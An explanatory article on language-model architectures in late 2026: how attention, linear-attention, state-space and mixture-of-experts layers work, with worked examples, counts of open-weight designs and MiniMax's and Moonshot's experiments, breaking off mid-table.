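# Will the transformer stay dominant, and are varied AI models safer?

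## What an AI architecture is and which designs lead in late 2026

An AI model's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations its neural network performs and how they connect. It doesn't include the training data or the numbers the model learns. Nearly every leading language model descends from the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation is attention, which moves information between positions in a text. Some developers now replace part of that operation with substitutes that need less computation. Nobody knows yet whether the substitutes will become dominant, or how that would affect AI safety research.

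### Tokens, layers and parameters

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Granite 4.1 30B, a conventional model from IBM, is a good reference point. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists its dimensions in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online collection of model diagrams and fact sheets. Its vocabulary has 100,352 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 64 layers.

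In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are entries in the matrices that the layers multiply those vectors by. Granite has 30 billion parameters. The architecture determines where the matrices go and how large they are, but training determines the values in them, so two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently.

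### Full attention, step by step

Attention is older than the transformer. Earlier translation systems read a sentence token by token and compressed it into a running summary. In *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, Raschka explains that this failed on longer texts because a summary of fixed size can hold only so much. Researchers added attention so that the system could look back at the original words, and the transformer later kept attention but dropped the running summary.

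For each token, an attention layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what the position has to offer, and the value is the content the layer copies across if the two match. For a whole text at once the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all T tokens as rows, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ is a T × T table with a relevance score for every pair of positions. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the number of entries. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values. In a model that writes text from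 left to right, the layer also blanks out each token's scores for later positions.

Take the three tokens "The", "dog" and "barked", and shrink every query, key and value to a single number, so that √d is 1. Let the keys be 0, 2 and 1, the values 10, 20 and 30, and the query for "barked" 1. The scores for "barked" are then 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, with a total of 11.11, so the weights come to 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The new content at "barked" is 0.09 × 10 + 0.67 × 20 + 0.24 × 30, or about 21.5, and most of it comes from "dog". With a query of 0.5 for "dog", the full table of weights is:

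| Position updated | "The" | "dog" | "barked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1.00 | – | – |
| "dog" | 0.27 | 0.73 | – |
| "barked" | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

A real layer runs many such calculations, called heads, in parallel with different learned matrices. Granite has 32 of them in each layer.

### Why long texts are expensive

Three tokens needed six weights. In general, T tokens need T(T + 1)/2, so doubling the text from one thousand tokens to two thousand roughly quadruples the number of weights, from 500,500 to 2,001,000. At a million tokens, a length that many developers now advertise, each head in each layer would have to compute about 500 billion weights. The total computation for full attention, in which each position can draw on every earlier one, therefore grows with the square of the text's length.

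Long texts also take memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text gets longer, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. For each token, Granite stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for 8 heads in each of 64 layers, at two bytes a number. That makes 256 KiB per token, and 32 GiB for one text at the model's limit of 131,072 tokens.

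The figure would be four times larger if Granite stored separate keys and values for all 32 heads, but it uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced, stores a compressed version and rebuilds the keys and values when the layer needs them. It is not settled how much sharing lowers quality. Raschka cites tests in which sharing did about as well as separate keys and values, but also DeepSeek's own tests, in which sharing did worse and compression did not. Both methods shrink the cache without changing which tokens the model can attend to, so a model with either can still have full attention.

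### Four departures from the standard layer

**Sparse attention** restricts each position to a subset of the earlier ones. The simple version is a sliding window. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of every six layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, and the sixth attends to all earlier tokens. DeepSeek Sparse Attention learns which tokens to use. A small indexer scores the earlier tokens, a selector keeps the highest-scoring ones, and ordinary attention runs only on those. Several recent models keep 2,048, which is about 0.2% of a million-token text. The indexer still has to score the earlier tokens each time, so computation still grows quadratically with text length, though each comparison takes less of it. The model also has to keep the full cache, because any earlier token might be selected later.

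**Linear attention** brings back the running summary. It drops the softmax, so a layer can compute Q(KᵀV) instead of (QKᵀ)V, and KᵀV is a table whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The layer builds this table by adding key times value for each new token. In the example above, the table is a single number, which goes from 0 to 40 to 70. Multiplying it by the query and dividing by the sum of the keys gives 23.3 for "barked", not far from 21.5. Total computation now grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But many other keys and values would also have produced 70, so the layer can't recover exactly what "dog" contributed. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, improves on this with learned gates that control how much old memory fades and how strongly new content is added. It is still less exact than attention at finding a particular earlier item, so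 the newer Qwen models keep one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers, according to Raschka.

**State-space layers**, the best known of which is Mamba, also carry a memory of fixed size but update it differently. In simplified form, hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ and yₜ = cₜhₜ, where x is the input, h the memory, y the output, and a controls how quickly the memory fades. Mamba computes a, b and c from the current token, so some tokens have a lasting effect on the memory and others have almost none. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 48 Mamba-2 layers and only 12 attention layers. Its cache grows by 12 KiB per token, compared with 256 KiB for Granite, even though Nemotron has eighteen times as many parameters. A model that mixes attention with linear-attention or state-space layers is called a hybrid.

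**Mixture of experts** changes the feed-forward step but not how information moves between positions. The layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that one version of Google's Gemma 4 has 25.2 billion parameters but uses about 3.8 billion for any given token. Each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, this version scored 82.6, against 85.2 for the 31-billion-parameter dense version, which uses every parameter for every token. Mixture of experts saves computation but not memory, because all the experts must still be loaded. Developers combine it with every kind of attention described here, so a mixture-of-experts model may or may not be a hybrid.

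### Three kinds of variety

People who call the supply of AI models varied, or not varied enough, may mean any of three things.

One company can build models with different architectures. NVIDIA makes the Nemotron hybrids, and in October 2026 it also released a 4-billion-parameter transformer with attention in every block.

*Variety in model family* means having models from different families. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a base model, data or training recipe. Google has at least two, the closed Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma models.

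*Variety in developer* is the easiest kind to count, but it can mislead because different developers may use the same architecture. The team behind Soofi S, a German-English model, used the unmodified architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano but trained its parameters separately, on 26.68 trillion tokens the team chose itself. Nous Research made Arete 27B by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, so Arete inherited its starting parameters as well as its architecture.

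### How open-weight models now divide

The most detailed public count comes from the same gallery. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, in a copy from 2 December 2026, covers 138 models, including 23 linear-attention hybrids, 9 models with Mamba-type or mLSTM layers (mLSTM is another design with a fixed-size memory) and 14 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In September these counts were 15, 7 and 6. Part of the rise reflects a longer list, though the number of models using DeepSeek's method more than doubled.

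His categories overlap because one model can combine several mechanisms. The table below lists each model once, in the first row that applies.

| Type of attention | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention mixed with attention layers | 23 | 17% |
| Mamba-type or mLSTM layers | 9 | 7% |
| Learned sparse or compressed attention, from DeepSeek or others | 18 | 13% |
| Local windows mixed with layers that reach the whole text | 40 | 29% |
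| No windows, learned selection or fixed-size memory | 48 | 35% |

So 88 of the 138 models, or 64%, have neither a fixed-size memory nor a learned selection of tokens. These 88 aren't all alike, since four are small Liquid AI models that rely heavily on short convolutions, which combine only neighbouring tokens.

Whether the transformer still dominates depends a good deal on how strictly the word is defined. If every layer must be able to attend to the whole text, only about a third of these models qualify. If any use of attention is enough, 137 qualify, and the only exception is xLSTM, a 7-billion-parameter model. Raschka writes that Kimi Linear, a hybrid, keeps "the same broad transformer skeleton". A forecast that the transformer will persist can therefore be nearly safe or already doubtful, depending on the definition.

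The count is also limited because one researcher chose the models. In *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka explains that he began with figures from his own articles, adds models as he works through new reports, and covers only the text-processing part of each model. He counts releases, not use or ability, so a 1-billion-parameter security tool from Cisco counts the same as Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter hybrid. The entries also aren't independent decisions. Of the 23 linear-attention hybrids, 13 belong to three Chinese families (Qwen, Ling and Kimi), and at least three more are other developers' reworkings of Qwen or Kimi models.

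The list also includes old models such as GPT-2, so the total is a poor guide to current practice. Of the 23 models with release dates between 3 October and 23 November 2026, 5 have linear-attention or Mamba layers (which keep a fixed-size memory), 6 use learned sparse attention without such a memory, and 12 have neither. The sample is small, but its models depart from the standard design more often than those on the full list.

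None of this shows which design is best. Raschka points out that no public experiments train the different architectures on the same data, so a model's good score may come more from its training data than from its architecture.

### What the closed developers disclose

The gallery can't cover the strongest closed models because their developers publish so little about them, though Google discloses the most. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts, "transformer-based" model, a term that could also cover a hybrid. It doesn't specify the number of layers or parameters, or the type of attention.

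The documentation for later Flash models leads back to that one statement. Google builds Gemini 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). For the architecture of 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the card for 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers them to the card for 3 Pro. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship, the commentator thezvi's summary of the 14-page card, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, mentions data, hardware and benchmarks but no architecture. This is only weak evidence that the card omits the architecture, because a summary can leave things out.

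Google is much more open about the architecture of its open-weight models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes dense and mixture-of-experts models from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, and anyone can check the layers against the published files. Secrecy here seems to depend more on the product than on the company.

OpenAI is vaguer about its flagship. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, it credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which are stages and aims of training rather than a design. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for European regulators, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This means Astra did not inherit an earlier model's parameters, though it could still use the same architecture. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use grouped-query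 attention with sliding windows, and Astra may or may not resemble them.

Raschka's count of 138 models includes none from Anthropic, so outsiders have no open-weight Anthropic model to help them guess at Claude's design. Any claim about what "leading models" use therefore rests on evidence from open-weight models and Google's one statement about Gemini 3.

### The forecasts and the dispute over safety

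There are three competing forecasts. In the first, the transformer stays dominant, with attention as its main mechanism, and engineers reduce the computation attention needs enough to make very long texts practical. In the second, hybrids gradually replace the transformer as linear-attention and state-space layers make up more of each model. In the third, a different kind of system overtakes both, perhaps one that learns to predict how an environment changes instead of which token comes next.

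People also disagree about whether a varied set of models is safer. Some argue that it is, because a flaw or an attack that defeats one model is less likely to defeat them all. Others argue that variety makes safety work harder to share, because researchers may have to rebuild their tools and tests for each new design.

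## The case that the transformer stays dominant

The transformer will stay dominant as long as no rival becomes so much better that developers will pay to switch, even if attention isn't the best possible design. "Transformer" here means a model that moves information mainly by softmax attention over stored tokens, whether or not every layer can reach the whole text.

### A moving target

Developers keep improving the transformer, so a rival that matches today's version in a small test will have to match a better one by the time it is ready. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Shanghai developer MiniMax, describes one of the improvements made without changing attention. MiniMax trained two mixture-of-experts models on 500 billion tokens each. Both had 17.8 billion parameters and used 2 billion per token, but one had 32 experts and used 2 at a time, while the other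 had 128 smaller experts and used 8. The smaller experts raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 19.6 to 24.1, and the score on a programming test from 29.7 to 32.5.

A hybrid could use smaller experts too, so gains like these favour whichever design most developers are already tuning, rather than attention itself. They also narrow what a more efficient form of attention can offer. Haohai Sun, MiniMax's head of pre-training, argues in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, an October 2025 post, that a developer who wants the same quality from less training data would probably bet on something other than efficient attention. Efficient attention is meant to save computation, and users won't accept the saving if quality drops.

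### The hardware lottery and the price of a fair test

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the phrase "hardware lottery" in 2020 for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Attention may have won this way, since it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, and engineers have spent years writing software for it. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) write that one drawback of linear attention is that most software and hardware is built for softmax attention.

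In theory, according to Sun, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention after a few thousand tokens, which is short by current standards. In practice many linear designs are memory-bound, meaning that the chip spends its time moving numbers around and leaves much of its capacity for multiplication idle. He names three further problems in running such a model for users:

- Developers save memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, and linear attention is far more sensitive to the lost precision.
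- Many requests begin with text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and software saves money by reusing that work. An attention model can reuse its cache up to any token. A linear layer has only its latest running total, unless the software saved copies along the way.
- In speculative decoding, a cheap method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. When the model rejects a draft, attention software deletes a few cache entries, but a linear layer has to restore an earlier memory.

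All of these problems can be fixed, but somebody has to pay for the fixes before knowing whether the new design is worth having, and finding that out is expensive too. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test at MiniMax. The team trained two 109-billion-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens each, one with full attention and one with sparse attention. They also converted a late checkpoint of the full-attention model to sparse attention and trained it on 400 billion more tokens. Measured as parameters used per token times tokens, these runs amounted to about 13% of the pre-training of M2, MiniMax's flagship at the time of Sun's post, and they tested only one alternative.

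Smaller tests need less computation but can mislead. Sun writes that the computation needed for a statistically clear result grows very quickly as tasks get harder, and that a result on last month's training data might reverse on this month's. The model size needed for a realistic test also keeps rising. MiniMax's M2 had 230 billion parameters, and its M4, released about fourteen months later, has 2.74 trillion.

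### What a fixed-size memory has to discard

Better software can't remove the limit on how much a fixed-size memory holds. A memory of b bits has at most 2ᵇ different states. If a model must read a string and then repeat it, any two different strings have to leave its memory in different states. A random string of n letters from a 26-letter alphabet carries about 4.7n bits, so a memory of 1,000 bits can't reliably hold more than 212 letters. A key-value cache doesn't have this fixed limit because it grows with the string.

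Samy Jelassi and colleagues compared the two designs on copying in *Repeat After Me* (2024) and found that transformers did better on long strings. Simran Arora and colleagues studied a more natural version of the task, associative recall, in *Zoology* (2023). The model reads pairs of items, such as names and phone numbers, and must later recall the partner of one of them. Arora's team traced most of the quality gap between attention models and the attention-free models of the time to this skill.

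Those results are now outdated, and capacity is seldom the main constraint. A single table of 128 × 128 numbers at 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits, and a large model can have hundreds of these tables. The harder problem is selecting what to keep, because the layer must do this before it processes the later text that determines which information is needed.

The weakness remained in August 2026, at least in transformers that researchers had converted to linear attention after training. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared scores for finding one item in a text of about 4,000 tokens. On one version of the task, two converted copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0 and 0.2%. The original model scored 12.6% when it could attend only to the first 4 tokens and the latest 124. All three did badly, as one would expect of models that can't look back at the whole text. The comparison leaves out hybrids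 that keep some full-attention layers, so it is weak evidence about the designs that developers now release.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) study hybrids using a task that requires a chain of look-ups. The prompt contains L tables, a starting value and a final query. The model looks up the starting value in the first table, uses the result and part of the query to find an entry in the second, and continues in this way to the last table. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so a layer that reads from left to right with a fixed-size memory passes each table before it knows which entry it will need.

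Earlier work by Chen, Peng and Wu (2025) had shown that L + 1 full-attention layers are enough for this, even in a network whose size grows very slowly with the length of the prompt. Ye and colleagues prove that a hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers, each followed by 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers, can't do it whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2))

where H is the number of heads per layer, d the amount of numbers each head works with, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. With two tables, one full-attention layer and 4,096 linear layers fail at something that three full-attention layers can do. The proof covers any layer that carries a fixed-size memory forward, so it includes Mamba and Gated DeltaNet.

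The theorem has little practical force against hybrids because of its assumptions. With two tables, the condition becomes H · d · p ≤ n^(1/1024). The proof assumes that H · d · p is at least 2, so the prompt must have at least 2¹⁰²⁴ tokens, a number with 309 digits. The theorem describes what happens as prompts grow without limit while the model stays small, so it implies nothing definite about a prompt of a million tokens.

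The comparison is also uneven, because the failing hybrid has two fewer full-attention layers than the network that succeeds. A pure transformer with only L layers fails as well. A hybrid with L + 1 full-attention layers could still solve the task, because its linear layers would only have to pass their input along. So the theorem shows that linear layers can't make up for missing attention layers, which is a good reason for developers to keep some attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 12 full-attention layers, so the limit would only affect it on chains of about a dozen look-ups or more.

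Those look-ups would also have to happen inside one pass through the network. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that even a small one-layer transformer can solve the task if it writes out its intermediate steps, as reasoning models do. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and write that its implications need checking in practice.

They prove a limit for sparse attention too. The task is to mark each number in a list that forms a multiple of M when added to some earlier number. One layer of full attention can do this with a single small head, but one layer of sparse attention that selects blocks of B tokens must grow in proportion to B. Real models have dozens of layers, so this hardly settles anything either, but it means that fixed-size memories aren't the only lossy choice in theory.

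### MiniMax tries linear attention and drops it

The best practical evidence comes from MiniMax, which has now shipped three different kinds of attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes tests of hybrid models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that used full attention in every eighth layer and a kind that needs less compute in the rest. MiniMax tried sliding windows in those other layers, but models with larger windows trained more slowly than models with Lightning Attention, the company's preferred form of linear attention. It then used Lightning Attention in a large model, Text-01, and in a reasoning model, M1.

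Sun recalls that the hybrid at first looked as good as full attention on the tests everyone used then, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and long documents. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts in sequence. His team built a substitute test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses it missed. M1 also had serious problems with numerical precision during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

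For M2 the company went back to full attention in all 62 layers. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, it had found no cheaper variant that reliably matched full attention in production. The report backs this with figures for hybrids that mix full attention with sliding windows, which MiniMax trained for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. A selection:

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with sliding windows |
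|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

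The first four rows show why MiniMax distrusted standard tests. A developer who checked only general knowledge, mathematics and texts of 32,000 tokens would have seen no difference. The results in the last three rows, which come from models trained further on example answers, are more mixed.

These numbers are weaker evidence against linear attention than people sometimes assume, because they concern sliding windows, which cut off the distant past entirely. Neither Sun's post nor the technical report gives a score for the multi-hop deficit in the Lightning Attention hybrid, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

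The windows may also have been at a disadvantage because MiniMax added them late, to models that had already trained with full attention. Sun suggests that they failed because heads that search the whole text form early in training, and later training can hardly change them. A model trained with windows from the start might do better. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that sliding-window hybrids matched or surpassed full attention once they had an "attention sink", a learned bias that lets a head attend to almost nothing when nothing is relevant. Sun denies that sinks were the problem at MiniMax, and his colleagues did try adding sink tokens. But sink tokens are different from Xiaomi's learned bias, so the two companies may not have tested the same thing.

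### M3 and the engineering reply

Those who expect hybrids to win can answer that everything on Sun's list comes from immature engineering. Sun partly agrees. He writes that the three problems with running linear models all "seem solvable", and he expects the benefits of linear and sparse attention to appear gradually as texts get longer and growth in computing power slows. On this reading, MiniMax went back to full attention in 2025 because its tests and software weren't ready.

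By June 2026 it had moved again, this time to learned sparse attention in M3. The method is much like DeepSeek's, except that M3's indexer, called the index branch, picks blocks of 128 tokens instead of single tokens. It keeps 16 blocks, or at most 2,048 tokens, and always includes the block around the current token. Some of M3's layers still use full attention.

In its launch post, MiniMax calls quadratic growth the "inherent flaw" of full attention and presents the new method as a way to avoid it. Like DeepSeek's method, it reduces the quadratic growth but doesn't eliminate it. By the formulas Lai and colleagues give, full attention with their settings takes 16,384N² operations for N tokens. Sparse attention takes 512N² for the index branch and about 67 million × N for the attention (assuming index vectors of 128 numbers, which reproduces the published result). At a million tokens, the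 total is 28.4 times smaller. The index branch makes up nearly 90% of that total and also grows quadratically, so with these settings the saving can never exceed a factor of 32. The measured gains were smaller, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text.

Quality held up well in the 109-billion-parameter comparison. The model trained with sparse attention from the start scored 67.2 on general knowledge, against 67.0 for full attention, and 77.5 against 75.0 on retrieval from 32,000 tokens. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 against 72.0 on one set of tests at 128,000 tokens and 45.9 against 46.5 on another set at the same length. In the second set, it scored 2.1 points lower than full attention on finding and ranking documents. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval. They work for the company that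 sells the model, but they compared matched models, and public evidence on architectures usually lacks such comparisons.

The software problems mostly went away. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, supported M3 from the day of its release, including speculative decoding and the reuse of earlier work on a shared prompt. This was possible because M3 keeps an ordinary key-value cache and is sparse only in how it reads from that cache. Sun's precision problem with stored running memories didn't arise, because M3 has none.

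MiniMax has since kept to this course despite hardware limits that might have pushed it towards a fixed-size memory. It built M4, released on 3 December 2026, for Chinese chips from Huawei and T-Head, and its main constraint was a shortage of fast memory, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). The company cut the cache to a quarter of its size and moved most of it to ordinary solid-state drives, rather than use linear-attention layers, which need no growing cache. MiniMax says M4 matches the best Chinese models on most tasks but lags well behind the best models from elsewhere.

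M3 therefore gives the engineering reply considerable support. In October 2025, MiniMax had found no reliable substitute for full attention. Eight months later, after a larger test and much new software, it was selling one. If "transformer" means full attention in every layer, MiniMax has abandoned it. But M3 can still go back to any earlier token, so MiniMax hasn't conceded that a fixed-size memory is good enough.

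Lai and colleagues say they stayed with softmax attention so they could reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. It's less clear that MiniMax rejected fixed-size memories because of what they forget, so M3 is better evidence for the hardware lottery than for the recall argument. Switching can become easier, especially if other developers do the work first, as Moonshot has begun to do with its Kimi hybrids.

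## The case that hybrids gradually replace full attention

A hybrid uses full attention in only a few of its layers, on the assumption that the model doesn't need it in the rest. MiniMax took this approach with Text-01 but dropped it for M2. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, tried it again with a better memory mechanism. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter hybrid that performed nearly as well as the best closed models.

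### The delta rule

Plain linear attention only adds to its memory. If a text gives the price of apples as 50 and later changes it to 30, the layer adds 30 to the stored 50, and looking up the price returns 80.

The delta rule avoids this by checking before it writes. The layer looks up what its memory currently returns for the new key, subtracts that prediction from the new value, and writes only the difference. Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version, also has gates that fade old content before the comparison. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, give the update in a form that simplifies to:

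Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁Dₜ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁Dₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

W is the memory, a table of numbers that turns a key into a value. The key kₜ and value vₜ come from the current token. Dₜ holds the gates, one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the key. The part in brackets is the error, and βₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of it the layer corrects. To read the memory, the layer multiplies W by a query.

Let the key for apples be (1, 0) and the key for pears (0, 1), so that the memory is just two prices. It holds 50 for apples and 20 for pears when the new apple price of 30 arrives. Take β = 0.8, a gate of 0.5 for the first entry and a gate of 1 for the second. The gates fade the memory to 25 and 20. The prediction for apples is now 25, the error is 5, and the layer adds 0.8 × 5 = 4, which makes 29. Other rules give different results on the same input:

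| Rule | Apples | Pears |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 80 | 20 |
| Delta rule without gates | 34 | 20 |
| Gated DeltaNet, one gate of 0.5 for the whole memory | 29 | 10 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, gates of 0.5 and 1 | 29 | 20 |
| Correct prices | 30 | 20 |

Unlike Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention can forget the apple price without also forgetting the pear price, if the network has learned to set its gates well.

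*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, describes the correction as a step of training. If the layer measures its error as ½‖v − Wk‖², one step of gradient descent with step size β is exactly the delta rule. So while processing the text, the layer in effect keeps training a very small model on it.

The example is easy because the two keys don't overlap. If the key for pears were (0.6, 0.8), every correction to the apple price would also shift the pear price by 60% as much. The keys in *Kimi Linear* have 128 entries, so at most 128 keys can have no overlap with each other. The delta rule uses the space much better than addition does, but the limit from the last section remains, so Zhang and colleagues keep some attention layers.

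### Two matched comparisons

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of architecture by training models with the same recipe on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Moonshot's Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. It has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every layer of multi-head latent attention, a compressed form of full attention. One comparison model used latent attention in every layer, and another used Gated DeltaNet in place of Kimi Delta Attention.

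| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), 4K tokens | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| Long-text tasks (RULER), 128K tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |

Kimi Linear also needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times faster at a million tokens. In the middle column, the hybrid with the older linear layer roughly tied with full attention, so on these two tests the lead came from the finer gates rather than from mixing linear and full attention.

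In a smaller set of runs, Zhang and colleagues tested how many attention layers a hybrid needs. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, on text that differed from the training data. Perplexity was 5.77 with full attention in every layer, 5.66 with one linear layer per attention layer, 5.65 with three, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. The hybrid still beat full attention when they removed either the short convolution or the output gate from Moonshot's linear layers, with perplexities of 5.70 and 5.67 respectively.

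These runs may help explain why MiniMax had a worse experience. Its Text-01 model had seven linear layers for each attention layer, and the linear layers used Lightning Attention, which doesn't use the delta rule.

Moonshot sells the design it tested, so a comparison from elsewhere is useful. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, did one at Meta with models of about 1 billion parameters. They gave each design the same training computation, 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The cheaper designs could therefore read 71 to 73 billion tokens, against 60 billion for full attention. Loss, like perplexity, is better when lower:

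| Design | Cache at 8K tokens | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 256 MiB | 2.750 | 52.0 |
| Sliding windows with some full attention | 63 MiB | 2.724 | 53.8 |
| Mamba only | 13 MiB | 2.736 | 53.5 |
| Hybrid, attention and Mamba in separate layers | 43 MiB | 2.716 | 54.0 |
| Hybrid, with some layers combining both | 38 MiB | 2.709 | 54.9 |

Even Mamba alone beat full attention here, which suggests that these tests don't measure recall well. After further training on summaries of government reports, full attention scored 20.6, the hybrid with separate layers 19.6, the one with combined layers 20.8, and Mamba 13.1. On a trivia test, full attention scored 51.9, the hybrids 51.7 and 51.0, and Mamba 36.5. The hybrids therefore performed about as well as full attention on tasks that depend on finding things in a text.

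Bae and colleagues also tested whether models trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens could find a seven-digit number hidden in texts of up to 14,000. Full attention failed almost completely beyond 8,000 tokens, while the hybrids held up to about 12,000. The test somewhat understates what full attention can do, because the failure came from how it encodes positions, which developers normally fix by training further on longer texts.

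A hybrid's performance depends heavily on its layout. Equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers gave the lowest loss, and about one attention layer to five Mamba layers gave the best balance between loss and speed. But when Bae and colleagues put attention at the front of the network, the hybrid did worse than either pure design. A developer who gets poor results from one hybrid may only have chosen a bad layout.

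The study's largest models had 3 billion parameters, and its longest texts were 32,000 tokens. The study and *Kimi Linear* together make a good case that hybrids at least match full attention at small and medium scale. Sun's complaint at MiniMax was about what happens at larger scale.

### From Kimi Linear to K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 is about 58 times the size of Kimi Linear. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier model. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use latent attention over the whole text. K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers and changes the other 24 to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, where an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query.

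In K3, 69 of the 93 layers are linear, and a linear layer has no cache that grows with the text. The growing cache is therefore 69/93, or about 74%, smaller than it would be if all 93 layers used the same latent attention as the other 24.

Suppose each attention layer stores 512 two-byte numbers per token, or 1 KiB, which is a typical size for latent attention but not a published figure for K3. For a single text of 1,048,576 tokens, K3's 24 attention layers would then need 24 GiB, compared with 93 GiB if all 93 layers used attention. If K3 kept the 128 × 128 tables of Kimi Linear and had 100 heads per layer, its 69 linear layers would add only about 0.2 GiB in total, at two bytes a number. The advantage disappears on short texts because, with these assumed sizes, a linear layer's memory takes more space than an attention layer's cache until the text passes about 3,200 tokens.

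Sparse attention reduces the data that the chip must read from memory for each new token, and these reads often limit how fast a model generates text. However, sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache.

### Why the indexer still matters

*Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the OneRec team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives a formula for the indexer's scores, in a version that scores blocks of text. For single tokens, the score of position s for the query at position t is:

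score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Each head has its own query qⱼ and weight wⱼ, both computed from token t, and all heads share one small key kₛ for each earlier token. Each score takes little work, but for a million-token sequence an indexer head computes about 500 billion scores per layer, while an attention head in the same layer attends to at most about 2 billion selected positions.

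The indexer also has to store its keys and read them. Suppose each takes 256 bytes, a quarter of what the attention layer stores for a token. At about a million tokens, the illustrative sizes then give:

| Layers | Stored for one text | Read for each new token |
|---|---|---|
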